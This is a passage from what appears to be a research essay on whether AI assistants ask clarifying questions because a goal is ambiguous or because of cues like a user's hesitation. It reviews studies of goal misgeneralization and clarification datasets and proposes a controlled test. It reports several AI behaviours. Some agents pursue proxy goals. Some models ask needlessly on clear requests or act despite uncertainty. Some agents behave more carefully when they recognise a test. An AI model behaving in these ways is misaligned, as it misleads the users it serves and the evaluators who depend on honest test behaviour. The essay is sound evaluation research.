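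Gopher asked for the values it needed and then answered when a problem had one or three unknowns. But it also asked a question when there were no unknowns. Given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?", although the instructions in its prompt were to provide the value once all the variables were known. The computer had asked a question before answering in all ten examples, so they fit the rule "ask at least once, then answer" as well as they fit "ask for whatever is missing".

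Gopher's success with one and three unknowns shows that it was tracking what was missing to some extent, but it asked a first question whether or not anything was missing. An assistant could similarly start asking because of a cue, then choose its next questions based on the information it lacks. The test is limited evidence about training because the examples were in a prompt and the researchers didn't retrain the model. Shah and colleagues also say that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so those examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

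Their other relevant experiment used an agent from earlier work on cultural transmission, which means learning by watching others, and was not designed to produce misgeneralization. The agent moved through a simulated 3D world with obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. It earned reward for each correct visit, lost reward for each wrong one, and could observe the rewards it had received. In some training episodes a partner bot visited the spheres in the right order and then disappeared at a random point. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone.

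Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the bot skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing reward. Over 100 randomly generated worlds, it did far worse than an agent moving at random. The first penalty was strong evidence that the bot was wrong, so the agent could have stopped following it then and worked out the order for itself.

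This is close to a failure of screening off, because the agent kept using its partner's path, which had been a reliable guide throughout training, after better evidence had contradicted it. The network's training may have encouraged this. The agent was never rewarded for following, but it was also trained on a separate task, predicting where the partner was, which probably made the partner's position easy for the network to use. The cue here was a partner's route rather than a tone of voice, and the error was following too much rather than asking at the wrong time, but in both problems an agent relies on another's behaviour without checking whether it is still informative.

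In 2019, Woodward and colleagues trained pairs of networks, an informed partner and an assistant, on several games. In one game, the reward fell by 0.4 whenever the partner moved, so the partner had a reason to leave the work to the assistant. The assistant learned which objects were the target from the partner's movements, and in some games from the partner staying still. Together they scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for a partner trained to work alone and 4.0 for a pair in which the assistant could see the target. When the researchers removed the assistant's memory, the score fell to 2.0.

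The partner's stillness in this experiment is the closest thing to a pause in these studies. But the partner always knew the target, so it never stayed still because it was unsure. Its stillness had a meaning that the two networks developed in training. A person might stand still to think, and an assistant that had learned to read stillness this way could mistake that for an answer.

Woodward and colleagues tested only a different version with people, in which the agents collected lemons or plums and saw the world as images. Ten people each played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without. The assistants scored 4.6 with the partners they had trained with and 4.2 with people, who scored 3.8 alone. The whole gap between training partners and people came from games in which the assistant inferred the wrong fruit. Without those games, the average score with people was 4.7, statistically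 the same as with the training partner.

People were therefore still better off with the assistant. The researchers' clearest example of co-adaptation is from another experiment, where the agents tended to start every game by moving in the same direction, which differed between training runs. The agents had apparently settled on a convention by chance, and an outsider would have no way of knowing it.

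### How rare the revealing cases can be

Later work helps show how many of the rare, revealing episodes training needs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study cases where a proxy goal and the true goal lead to the same behaviour in most training situations. They prove that if the share of situations that separate the two goals is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best possible score, an agent that fully pursues the proxy can still count as nearly optimal. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

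They then measured it in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to reach cheese that usually lay in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" was the proxy. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests and could learn to collect more keys than it needed. The researchers varied the share of separating mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents only on separating mazes.

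With ordinary training on randomly sampled mazes, agents in the corner and key games pursued the proxy goal unless at least about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this, and much longer training slightly lowered the share needed. Langosco and colleagues earlier found that 2% was enough in their modified CoinRun game.

The invented 2% in the folder example lies within this range, so it might be enough to rule out cue-driven deference in one setting but not in another. The comparison is rough, because these agents were small networks in simple games. A mouse that goes to an empty corner also misses the cheese, while half the disagreements in the folder example reduce the agent's reward by only a tenth. This smaller loss would tend to raise the share of disagreements needed.

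### Where the correlation comes from

Part of the correlation comes from how people behave. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found that puzzle players took longer over moves when their target was harder to reach. Someone who struggles to describe what they want will often both pause and describe it badly.

Training an assistant with simulated people can make the correlation between hesitation and ambiguity much stronger. In the standard assistance game, the person knows the goal, so the model gives them no reason to hesitate about it. A designer who wanted a more lifelike user could add hesitation by hand. An obvious way would be to count the goals that fit the request so far, treat that count as the user's own uncertainty, and insert a pause whenever it is high. Pauses and ambiguity would then coincide in every episode, so the cue rule would lose nothing and further training would not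 discourage it. Adding random pauses would help only as far as it produced enough episodes where the two disagreed. Pauses added to clear requests would hardly matter, since they lead only to needless questions that do little harm.

Datasets for teaching language models to ask clarifying questions can create a similar correlation through wording, because their makers often start with clear items and make some of them vaguer. *AmbiSteer* (2026) uses ClearVQA, a dataset that pairs each original, unambiguous question about an image with an ambiguous one about the same image. This pairing isolates the effect of wording well, but the vaguer question in each pair is always the one that needs clarifying.

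AmbigQA, an older dataset still in use, has the same pattern in reverse. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) uses a sample with 575 ambiguous questions and 2,460 more specific rewrites of them, about 4.3 each. A model could tell the ambiguous questions from their rewrites by how specific they are, without considering which answers are possible.

*ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to training. The researchers had Google's Gemini model rewrite a collection of 10,000 programming problems to make each one ambiguous, incomplete or self-contradictory, and write clarifying questions to go with them. This produced 29,896 examples in which the right response was a question. The researchers could mix these with the original problems, where the right response was code. A model trained on the mixture can learn to look for missing information, or for signs that the text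 has been altered.

In a separate test, the fine-tuned model asked a question on 63.61% of the modified problems, up from 24.12% before fine-tuning. It also solved about 75% of the unmodified problems, so it can't have asked questions about many of those. The test was based on problems curated by people, so the model probably didn't rely only on quirks of Gemini's style. It could still have been reacting to visible gaps, since it asked questions about 76% of the incomplete problems but only 49% of the self-contradictory ones, where nothing is missing and the model has to compare two statements. The difference could also arise because contradictions are harder to find.

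Wu and colleagues also reworded some problems that had prompted fewer questions than they expected, to make questions more likely. This makes sense for testing whether a model can ask at all, but it also removes some of the most useful cases for the issue here, in which a request is unclear but doesn't look it.

*Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) describes a coding assistant designed to decide from a prompt's wording whether to ask a clarifying question. A small text classifier rates how clear the prompt is. If the rating is too low, a second model writes a question, and otherwise a third model answers directly. The third model's uncertainty does not affect the decision. Another language model wrote the 4,161 examples used to train the classifier, which was right 73% of the time. The researchers had first collected real exchanges from GitHub, but these were so noisy that they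 made the system worse. They acknowledge that synthetic prompts may not capture the variety of real ones.

One of their examples of a vague prompt is "I need help connecting to a database. My code keeps throwing errors." It lacks detail and sounds like it came from somebody who is stuck. A classifier trained on such prompts could learn to respond to either feature, so it might give a higher rating to a terse, confident prompt that left out the same details.

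Some datasets now limit these giveaways. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a language model to write pairs of ambiguous and clear questions, with instructions that limit both to 25 words and restrict placeholders such as "that thing". This makes it harder to spot the ambiguous question by its length or by obviously vague words.

*A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) goes further by adding queries that look ambiguous but aren't. In one example, a user who has already mentioned working in the Northeast division asks when "the services of this division" are available. The paper's dataset, ClariEdge, has 1,071 ambiguous queries, 2,000 plainly clear ones and 821 that only look ambiguous. It also includes queries that look clear but turn out to be ambiguous. A question about "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" seems to have one answer until the system retrieves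 documents about Welsh, Breton and Cornish. He and colleagues compared ClariEdge with four widely used datasets and found that none of the four had queries that only look ambiguous.

The researchers asked a language model to write ambiguous questions and then had people check each one. Questions that were really ambiguous were labelled ambiguous, and those that the conversation settled became the deceptive queries. Many queries of both kinds therefore come from the same process, so a model can't separate them by writing style. Even people sometimes find the distinction hard. Two of the researchers labelled 80 examples independently and disagreed on four, all among the 20 deceptive ones.

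Current models also misjudge many of these queries. When He and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol written rules for when to ask, it recognized 93.3% of the ambiguous queries but correctly left alone only 48.1% of the deceptive ones. It also chose to clarify more than a quarter of the plainly clear ones, so part of the problem was that it asked too readily in general. The older GPT-4o made the opposite mistake, recognizing 48.1% of the ambiguous queries and leaving alone 92.4% of the deceptive ones. The researchers also trained a model with about 3 billion parameters on ClariEdge, and it scored above 90% on both. When they left the deceptive queries out of training, accuracy on borderline cases dropped sharply.

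That drop is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that the makeup of the training data affects whether a model asks questions because a query is ambiguous or because it looks vague. However, the queries in ClariEdge vary in how vague they look, not in how unsure the user sounds. A model could learn to ignore a misleading "this division" and still ask more questions when a user says "um".

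## Designing a test that separates cues from uncertainty

An experimenter can find out which rule an assistant follows by independently varying how clear the goal is and how hesitant the user sounds, then recording whether the assistant asks a question. To interpret the results, the experimenter also needs an explanation of how a cue can lead to a question.

### How a cue can lead to a question

When an assistant notices that several goals fit a request, it becomes uncertain and therefore defers. A hesitation cue can legitimately contribute by changing what the assistant believes about the goal, as the pause did in the earlier folder example. The assistant is at fault if the cue makes it ask a question regardless of what it believes.

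*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the same structure with hiring discrimination. An applicant's sex may affect the employer's decision both directly and through its effect on the applicant's qualifications. Only the direct effect is at issue in court. In a 1996 American ruling that Pearl quotes, the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been the same. The equivalent question here is whether the assistant would have asked if the user had sounded sure and all the evidence about the goal had been the same.

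Hesitation can also be a sign that the user will answer wrongly, which is another good reason to treat hesitant users differently. To rule out this reason, the simulated user should be equally accurate whether or not they hesitate, in both training and the test.

### Failing to notice and failing to act

If a confident user makes an unclear request to delete a folder and the assistant doesn't question it, the assistant may not have noticed that the request is unclear, for example because it stopped searching at the first matching folder. Or it may have been uncertain and deleted a folder anyway. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for models that can decline to answer a question. In its account, a model forms some confidence in its answer and then compares that confidence with a threshold, and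 either step can go wrong.

Both failures, to notice uncertainty and to act on it, occur in the puzzle task of Poelitz and colleagues. Look-alike pieces barely raised the models' stated uncertainty. Vague instructions did raise it, but the models still placed a piece on most of the turns where they were most uncertain.

A designer can accidentally build in a failure to act. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their assistant, which never asks in order to learn, with one that had the same belief but picked a goal at random according to that belief and pursued it. Their assistant acted decisively even when its belief was spread widely across possible goals, while the other was less decisive when unsure. The decisive assistant was often safer because it took steps that kept both likely goals within reach. A folder agent could similarly move a folder to a recycle bin. The experimenter should record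 such reversible steps separately from questions and permanent deletions, because the agent has neither asked nor risked an irreversible mistake.

The two failures need different remedies. An assistant that doesn't notice a second folder has to search better, while one that notices it and guesses has to respond differently to its uncertainty. The test should therefore both measure the assistant's uncertainty and count its questions.

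### Four combinations of goal and cue

The simplest design independently varies whether the goal is clear and whether a cue is present. The table shows how often three idealized helpers would ask if they made no mistakes.

| Goal | Hesitation cue | Uncertainty-driven helper | Cue-driven helper | Helper that always asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Absent | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Clear | Present | 0% | 100% | 100% |
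| Unclear | Absent | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Unclear | Present | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The uncertainty-driven and cue-driven helpers each ask half the time overall, as would a helper that tossed a coin, so comparing average ask rates won't distinguish them. The first two differ only when a confident user has an unclear goal or a hesitant user has a clear one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call revealing situations of this kind "distinguishing levels". Their training method doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance, but the two-by-two test does, because the experimenter has to choose which cue to vary. An assistant might respond to short messages or spelling mistakes instead of "um", and a test that varied only "um" would miss this. A thorough experimenter would vary pauses, hedges, self-corrections and other cues separately.

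### Why a nearly clear goal is needed

The uncertainty-driven helper in the table ignores the cue, but a helper can use the cue as evidence and still be uncertainty-driven. Both helpers behave the same way in all four combinations. When the goal is fully clear, the cue isn't strong enough to justify a question, and when two folders are equally likely, the helper asks with or without the cue. The cue can change the helper's behavior only when the goal is nearly clear.

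The next table uses the earlier folder payoffs, so the helper should ask unless it is more than 97.5% sure. The pause is again six times as likely if the user means the less likely folder.

| Goal | Belief in the likelier folder without and with the pause | Ignores the pause | Uses the pause as evidence | Cue-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9999, then 0.9994 | Never asks | Never asks | Asks only after a pause |
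| Nearly clear | 0.99, then 0.943 | Never asks | Asks only after a pause | Asks only after a pause |
| Unclear | 0.50, then 0.86 for the other folder | Always asks | Always asks | Asks only after a pause |

A cue-driven helper still asks after a pause when other evidence has settled the goal, so it fails the screening-off check.

This check works only if the goal is clear enough that the cue can't justify a question. If the task brought an ideal belief only to 0.99, asking after the pause would be correct, but the experimenter would count it as a fault. Since the threshold for asking is odds of 39 to 1, a cue that is k times as likely under the other goal can't justify a question if the odds start above 39k to 1. For the pause, k is 6, so the odds must start above 234 to 1, a belief of about 0.996. An experimenter who doesn't know how informative a cue is should make the goal much clearer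 than this.

### What to report

Suppose an experimenter tests an assistant and gets the results below, which are invented for illustration. "Uncertain" means the assistant's measured belief in the more likely folder was below 0.975.

| Goal | Uncertain, no cue | Uncertain, cue | Asks, no cue | Asks, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0% | 0% | 5% | 35% |
| Nearly clear | 10% | 60% | 13% | 71% |
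| Unclear | 90% | 90% | 77% | 89% |

With the cue fixed, the effect of ambiguity is the ask rate for unclear goals minus the ask rate for clear goals. This difference is 77 − 5 = 72 percentage points for users who sound sure and 89 − 35 = 54 for hesitant users. It would be 100 points in both cases for an ideal uncertainty-driven helper and zero for a purely cue-driven one, so this assistant responds to ambiguity.

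With ambiguity held fixed, the effect of the cue is 30 points when the goal is clear, 58 when it is nearly clear and 12 when it is unclear. The 30-point effect is evidence of the fault, because the cue should make no difference when the goal is clear.

The interaction is the amount by which the effect of ambiguity changes when the cue is present. Here it is 54 − 72 = −18 points, so the cue adds less when the goal is already unclear. This may be partly because the ask rate had little room to rise above 77%. The result also depends on the scale. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures how far a user's stance sways a model as the base-10 logarithm of a ratio of two rates. On this scale, the cue's effect on the ask rate would be 0.85 for clear goals, 0.74 for nearly clear ones and 0.06 for unclear ones. The effect is then largest when the goal is clear, whereas in percentage points it is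 largest when the goal is nearly clear. The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results.

The last quantity is the share of the cue's effect that passes through measured uncertainty. It depends on how often the assistant asks when it is uncertain and when it isn't. Suppose these rates are the same at all three levels of clarity.

| | Asks when not uncertain | Asks when uncertain |
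|---|---|---|
| No cue | 5% | 85% |
| Cue | 35% | 95% |

When the goal is nearly clear, the cue raises the ask rate from 13% to 71%. Pearl's natural direct effect is the change that would occur if the cue were added but the assistant's uncertainty stayed as it would have been without it. The assistant would then be uncertain in 10% of episodes. With the cue present, it asks 35% of the time when certain and 95% of the time when uncertain, so it would ask in 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 95 = 41% of episodes. The direct effect is therefore 41 − 13 = 28 points. The other 30 points come from the cue making the assistant uncertain more often, so about 52% (30/58) of the total effect passes through uncertainty.

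The experimenter could also calculate the indirect effect by leaving out the cue and raising only the uncertainty, from 10% to 60%. The ask rate would then rise from 13% to 53%, and uncertainty's share of the total effect would be 40/58, or 69%. But the direct effect of 28 points and this indirect effect of 40 add up to 68, which is 10 more than the total effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total if the indirect effect is calculated with the cause present, as in the first calculation. The 10-point difference arises because the cue and uncertainty interact. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* lists this quantity as mediated interaction.

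Many studies estimate the indirect effect by multiplying the cause's effect on the intermediate variable by that variable's effect on the outcome. According to *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, this method assumes that the cause and the intermediate variable don't interact, and it can't accommodate nonlinear effects. Kumaran and colleagues used a version of this method, with a logistic model, in an experiment that changed an AI model's internal confidence. They attributed 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to changes in the decision rule, and found a remaining direct effect equal to 39% of the total. They note that such parts don't sum exactly to the total but argue that their relative sizes are meaningful.

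Experimenters should report the share of the cue's effect that passes through uncertainty separately for each level of clarity. In the invented results, the cue doesn't change the assistant's uncertainty when the goal is clear or unclear, so all of its effect at those levels is direct. Averaged over the three levels, the cue's effect is about 33 points, of which 10, or 30%, pass through uncertainty. That percentage would rise if the experimenter included more tasks with nearly clear goals, even if the assistant stayed the same.

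The same results help locate the assistant's failures. When a user sounds sure but has an unclear goal, the assistant doesn't ask in 23% of episodes. That 23% is made up of 9.5% in which it doesn't notice the ambiguity and 13.5% in which it is uncertain but goes ahead.

Precise estimates need many episodes. With 100 in each cell, the 30-point cue effect has a margin of error of about 10 points, and the interaction of −18 points has a margin of about 15 points. Running each task both with and without the cue would usually narrow these margins.

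The experimenter sets the goal's clarity and the cue but only observes the assistant's uncertainty. If complicated requests make the assistant more uncertain and, for a separate reason, more inclined to ask, the calculation would overstate the effect of uncertainty. Pearl points out that a researcher can seldom test the same patient both with and without a treatment, but an experimenter can reset an AI assistant and replay an episode with and without the cue. This shows how the cue changed the assistant's uncertainty. It doesn't show what the assistant would do if the cue were present but its uncertainty were the same as without the cue. Testing that would require changing its internal state.

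### A version in a small gridworld

In a small game, the experimenter can calculate exactly what an ideal helper should believe. In Lazarski and Fisac's turn-taking game, the experimenter can work out the robot's belief after each move from the starting probabilities and the person's policy. The policy is needed because the same move can mean different things from different people. If the person is simulated, the experimenter writes the policy and so knows it.

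Suppose a grid has two crates, A to the north and B to the east, and a simulated person wants one of them. On each turn the person steps toward the crate they want with probability 0.9 and toward the other with probability 0.1. Each step north multiplies the odds of A by 9, so if the odds start even, they reach 81 to 1 after two steps north and 6,561 to 1 after four. If the payoffs are the same as in the folder example, the goal is unclear to a helper that has seen no steps, nearly clear after two and clear after four. The helper must then fetch a crate or ask; it can't just keep watching. It could ask by moving into the person's view, as the assistants of Woodward and colleagues did.

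The cue is a pause by the person just before the helper has to choose. Suppose the person pauses 30% of the time if they want crate B, which is harder to reach, and 5% of the time if they want crate A. A pause after two steps north lowers the odds of A from 81:1 to 13.5:1, so the helper should ask. A pause after four steps north lowers the odds only to about 1,094:1, so the helper should fetch A. Not pausing is weak evidence for A. It multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which doesn't change any of the decisions.

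The game also allows a sharper test, because a pause can make the person's goal clearer. After the person takes one step east, the odds that the goal is crate B are 9 to 1, and the helper should ask. If the person then pauses, the odds rise to 54 to 1, and the helper should fetch crate B. A helper that uses the pause as evidence should therefore stop asking, whereas a cue-driven helper would start asking when the person pauses.

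In another version, the person could pause equally often for both crates, so the pause would carry no information about the goal. This version requires a separate training run, because a helper trained on the first version would have learned that pauses are informative and could not know that this had changed.

The exact belief is the one the helper should hold, but the trained network may represent something different. To estimate what it represents, a small classifier, called a probe, can be trained to predict the person's crate from the network's internal activity. If the exact belief is evenly split but the probe confidently predicts crate A, the network probably doesn't represent the ambiguity. This evidence is only suggestive, because a probe can also pick up information that the network has but doesn't use.

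### A version for language models

With a language model, the experimenter can keep the request the same and vary whether a file listing in the conversation contains one matching folder or two. A written ticket that names the folder can make the goal clear. The cue might be a few added words, such as "um".

The experimenter then needs to measure the model's belief. Poelitz and colleagues listed 24 puzzle pieces and asked the model how likely each was to be the one its partner meant. These stated beliefs were much better calibrated than the probabilities the model assigned to its chosen piece when it answered. Those probabilities averaged 97%, although the model was right only 53% of the time.

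For requests without a ready list of candidate goals, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose possible goals and rate how well each fits the conversation. They avoid using the probabilities the model assigns to the text because these are often sensitive to irrelevant features such as typos and length. An added "um" could likewise shift a probability-based measure of belief without changing what the model thinks the user wants, making a direct effect of the cue look like one that works through uncertainty.

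Asking the model how likely each of two folders is reveals that the request may be ambiguous, so the belief question should go to a separate copy of the conversation. Kumaran and colleagues took a similar precaution by measuring confidence before they offered the models the option not to answer.

Stated beliefs are still a rough measure of a model's uncertainty. In the puzzle task, they distinguished correct from incorrect placements only moderately well. Lin and colleagues found that the confidence agents reported during long tasks didn't consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and answer probabilities each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, but neither captured everything in the model's internal state. If the measure misses part of the model's uncertainty, some of the cue's legitimate effect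 will look like a direct effect. A check with a fully settled goal avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on measuring belief.

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty without asking the model anything. It takes words that express doubt or certainty, finds the corresponding directions in the model's internal activity, and tracks how strongly the activity points toward doubt as the model reasons. One of its four categories is ambiguity. Because the directions come from words of doubt, the measure might respond to the user's "I think" as well as to the model's uncertainty. Before using it here, we would need to check for this by comparing its results on clear requests with and without hedges.

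### What else could produce the same results

Rewording a request can change the information it contains. Adding "the old one, I think" might make one folder more likely to be the one the user means, whereas adding "um" probably wouldn't. Bhalla and Gligorić limit this risk by appending phrases of low, medium or high certainty to otherwise identical prompts. A test could use the same approach to compare hesitant, neutral and emphatic versions of a request, because "I'm certain" is also a cue.

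Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, study how far a model's support for a claim follows the user's apparent belief. They use two language models to screen for prompts that introduce new evidence, and drop any prompt that either one flags. The two models flagged only 0.6% and 1.5% of the prompts, and mostly different ones, so this kind of screening may miss some. For the folder test, a more direct check would be to show each version to people who don't know the test's purpose and ask which folder the user means. If their answers are the same with and without the cue, the cue probably adds no information about the folder. Botas and colleagues also found that, in conversational prompts, every model followed the user's view more when one particular language model had written them, so the prompts should come from several writers.

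Changing the situation is a safer way to vary ambiguity than changing the words. Poelitz and colleagues rewrote the instructions in one experiment and swapped the available pieces in the other. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made tasks unclear by removing information. They found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice.

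A task can also stay clear after information is removed. Pu and colleagues ran agents on 233 altered workplace tasks. The agents always failed on 146, had mixed results on 54 and worked out the missing information on 15. The other 18 had become different tasks that could be completed as written. An experimenter who assumed that every alteration made the goal unclear would have put many tasks in the wrong row of the table.

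An agent may be unable to tell that a goal is unclear. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but a model that has information about only one of the films has only one answer to give. To find out which answers a model can reach, they have it list the possible answers, write a specific question for each, and answer those questions afresh. They count an answer if the model reliably gives it again.

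An experimenter could use a similar check to keep only requests for which the agent can identify both goals when prompted. Pu and colleagues also checked competence, keeping coding tasks only if every reference model solved the complete version at least once in three attempts. These filters make it easier to tell which rule an agent follows, but they also remove cases in which the agent fails to notice the ambiguity. The experimenter should therefore report results with and without the filters.

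If the folder agent has to search for the folders itself, a user's hesitation might prompt it to search more carefully, find the second folder and then ask. The cue would then lead to a question by creating real uncertainty. Giving the agent the complete file listing prevents this. A second version of the test, in which the agent does its own searching and its searches are recorded, would show how much this effect matters.

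Agents can also have different thresholds for asking. An uncertainty-driven assistant that asks only when it is less than 90% sure would not ask in the nearly clear case, even after the pause lowered its belief to 0.943, so it would seem to ignore the pause. To account for different thresholds, an experimenter can test many levels of belief and plot the ask rate against belief, with separate curves for trials with and without the cue. If the curves coincide, the cue probably acts only through belief, but if the cue raises the curve, it has a direct effect. Kumaran and colleagues fitted curves of this kind to find the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or decline, which was about 77% for GPT-4o.

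Instructions can move an agent's threshold for asking without making it better at choosing when to ask. *Dr. No* (2026) found that prompting models that answer questions about images to decline more readily improved their average score on one benchmark, apparently by making them more cautious in general. The experimenter should set the same penalties for mistakes and questions for every agent, and check that each agent's rate of asking changes when the penalties do. Kumaran and colleagues had to rephrase their instructions for one model because it barely responded to the threshold they gave it.

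An agent might also recognise that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. If it asked in every case, the effects of ambiguity and the cue would both disappear. If it was careful only when the goal was unclear, it would look more uncertainty-driven than it is in normal use. Starting a new session for each episode keeps the agent from seeing the same folders first with an "um" and then without. The experimenter can also place the unclear request in the middle of a longer, ordinary task and let the agent reply freely. Bhalla and Gligorić restricted models to one-word answers, which makes scoring easy but doesn't resemble normal use. The kind of task matters too, since all 18 models tested by Botas and colleagues followed the user's view more when given a task than in conversation. The agent may still recognise the test despite these steps, so the experimenter should also look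 for the same pattern in records of ordinary use.

### The missing experiment

Two searches of the preprint repository arXiv found no study that runs this whole design on an agent trained in an assistance game, but so small a search could easily have missed one. The Minecraft assistants of Laidlaw and colleagues would be suitable subjects because the experimenter would know the intended house, could vary how much of it the builder had revealed, and could add pauses unrelated to the goal. The assistants would also need a way to ask questions.

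## Unclear goals given without signs of confusion

An assistant whose deference depends on its uncertainty should ask more questions as a goal becomes less clear, even when the request sounds the same. Several studies come close to testing this by making a task ambiguous without making the user sound hesitant. The most informative is the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues. Other researchers deleted details from longer tasks and counted the questions agents asked. None of these studies varied how sure the user sounded, so they instead test whether models respond to ambiguity itself or to requests that look incomplete.

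### Vague instructions and look-alike pieces

In the puzzle task, a person called the Helper sees a target pattern of four blocks, and an AI model called the Worker sees 24 available pieces but not the target. The Helper describes a piece and where it goes, and the Worker places one or replies. Poelitz and colleagues replayed single turns from recordings of such games to three OpenAI models: GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026. Each model received the conversation so far, the board and the current instruction. They measured each model's uncertainty as the entropy of the beliefs it stated about the pieces in a separate call. Because they replayed turns one at a time, a model's question could not change what the Helper said next.

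In one experiment, the researchers replaced the Helper's instruction with versions of decreasing detail. The most detailed gave the piece's number, colour, pattern and position. The next left out the number, a vaguer one gave only the colour ("Place the pink piece"), and the vaguest was "Place the next piece." The Helper's original words were in the middle of the scale, which had four steps from most to least detailed.

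In the other experiment, the instruction stayed the same and the set of pieces changed. In the paper's example, "place the spiral piece", only one piece on the easiest board has a spiral, the original board has a couple of similar pieces, and the hardest board adds five look-alikes. The table shows the average change per step when the models saw the boards as images.

| Model | Accuracy, vaguer wording | Turns with a piece placed, vaguer wording | Entropy, vaguer wording | Accuracy, more look-alikes | Turns with a piece placed, more look-alikes | Entropy, more look-alikes |
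|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −21 points | −9 points | +0.31 nats | −12 points | 0 points | +0.05 nats |
| GPT-5 | −20 points | −24 points | +0.51 nats | −16 points | +1 point | +0.06 nats |
| GPT-5.5 | −16 points | −23 points | +0.47 nats | −16 points | +2 points | +0.06 nats |

As the wording became vaguer, the models reported more uncertainty, and the two newer ones increasingly held back instead of guessing. GPT-5 went from placing a piece almost every time to almost never, a drop of about 24 points per step over four steps. Look-alike pieces reduced accuracy nearly as much as vaguer wording did, but the models' reported uncertainty barely rose and they kept placing pieces as before.

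An ideal Worker would have treated the two changes more similarly. "Place the next piece" could mean any of 24 pieces, and if all were equally likely the entropy would be 3.2 nats, a rise of about 0.8 per step. If six pieces fit "the spiral piece" equally well, the entropy would be 1.8 nats, or about 0.9 per step over two steps. These are upper limits, because the earlier conversation may narrow the choice and some instructions may have distinguished the target from its look-alikes. Even so, the models' entropy rose by roughly 40% to 65% of the possible amount in the wording experiment and only about 6% or 7% in the other.

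In the models' stated beliefs, the piece rated most likely changed between the easiest and hardest boards on 38% of turns. In 79% of those cases the new piece was a look-alike, compared with about 15% if it had been a random piece. The models lost no more confidence when their top-rated piece changed than when it stayed the same. They had moved their belief from one piece to another instead of dividing it among the pieces that fit.

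### Could the models tell the pieces apart?

The models may have failed to see the differences between similar pieces. A Worker that mistakes a counter-clockwise spiral for a clockwise one has made a perceptual error, which is a kind of incompetence and is little evidence of what makes it defer.

Poelitz and colleagues also ran the experiments with text instead of images, listing each piece by colour and pattern so that the two spirals had different descriptions. On the original boards this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 53% to 66% and GPT-5's from 58% to 72%, so poor vision caused some of the errors. GPT-5.5 improved only from 67% to 70%, which could be chance.

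It doesn't explain the whole result, because look-alikes lowered accuracy even more on the text boards, by 16 to 25 points per step. Entropy rose by 0.11 to 0.19 nats, two to three times the rise with images but still far below the ideal. Only GPT-5.5 held back noticeably more, by 6 points per step. A model reading a text list could have checked every line against the instruction, but these models apparently often settled on one match, like the folder agent that stops searching at the first folder.

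Poor vision can explain why the models chose wrongly but not why they were so confident, because a Worker that can't distinguish two pieces should spread its belief over both.

The wording experiment is harder to interpret on its own because "Place the next piece" is both ambiguous and obviously short on detail. A model might hold back because it counted the matching pieces or because it learned to be cautious with vague instructions. The look-alike experiment separates these explanations by keeping the instruction the same while increasing the number of matches. The models responded only weakly to the increase, which suggests that much of their caution in the wording experiment came from how vague the instruction looked. This resembles cue-driven deference, except that the cue is missing detail instead of a sign that the person is unsure.

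### Failing to notice and failing to ask

The models did tend to hold back when their stated uncertainty was higher. On the original, unaltered turns, GPT-5's average entropy was 0.99 nats when it placed no piece and 0.49 when it placed one. The figures were 1.16 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5, and 1.87 and 1.58 for GPT-4.1. The correlation between uncertainty and holding back was modest, ranging from 0.18 to 0.39 across the models and both kinds of board.

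This suggests that the look-alike failure lies mostly in how the models form their uncertainty. A model that holds back when unsure will still act if the extra pieces never make it unsure. GPT-5 fits this description well on ordinary turns too. Its entropy when placing a piece was 0.49 nats, equivalent to choosing between fewer than two equally likely pieces, yet it placed the wrong piece 42% of the time.

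GPT-4.1 also failed to act on its uncertainty. Its entropy of 1.58 nats equals that of a choice among about five equally likely pieces, but it still placed a piece on the great majority of turns.

All three models asked few questions. With images, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the turns that called for a piece, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Nearly all their questions named the specific source of confusion. Poelitz and colleagues tested whether the questions came at useful moments by comparing turns on which the Worker in the recorded game had chosen wrongly with turns on which it had chosen correctly. With images, GPT-5 asked on 22% of the turns with wrong choices and 11% of those with correct ones. With text boards, the rates were 29% and 27%, which could easily be a chance difference. The other two models asked too rarely for a reliable comparison.

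The 11% and 27% are rough false-alarm rates because they depend on whether the recorded Worker chose correctly. If that Worker only guessed correctly, another model's question could still have been necessary.

### Removing details from longer tasks

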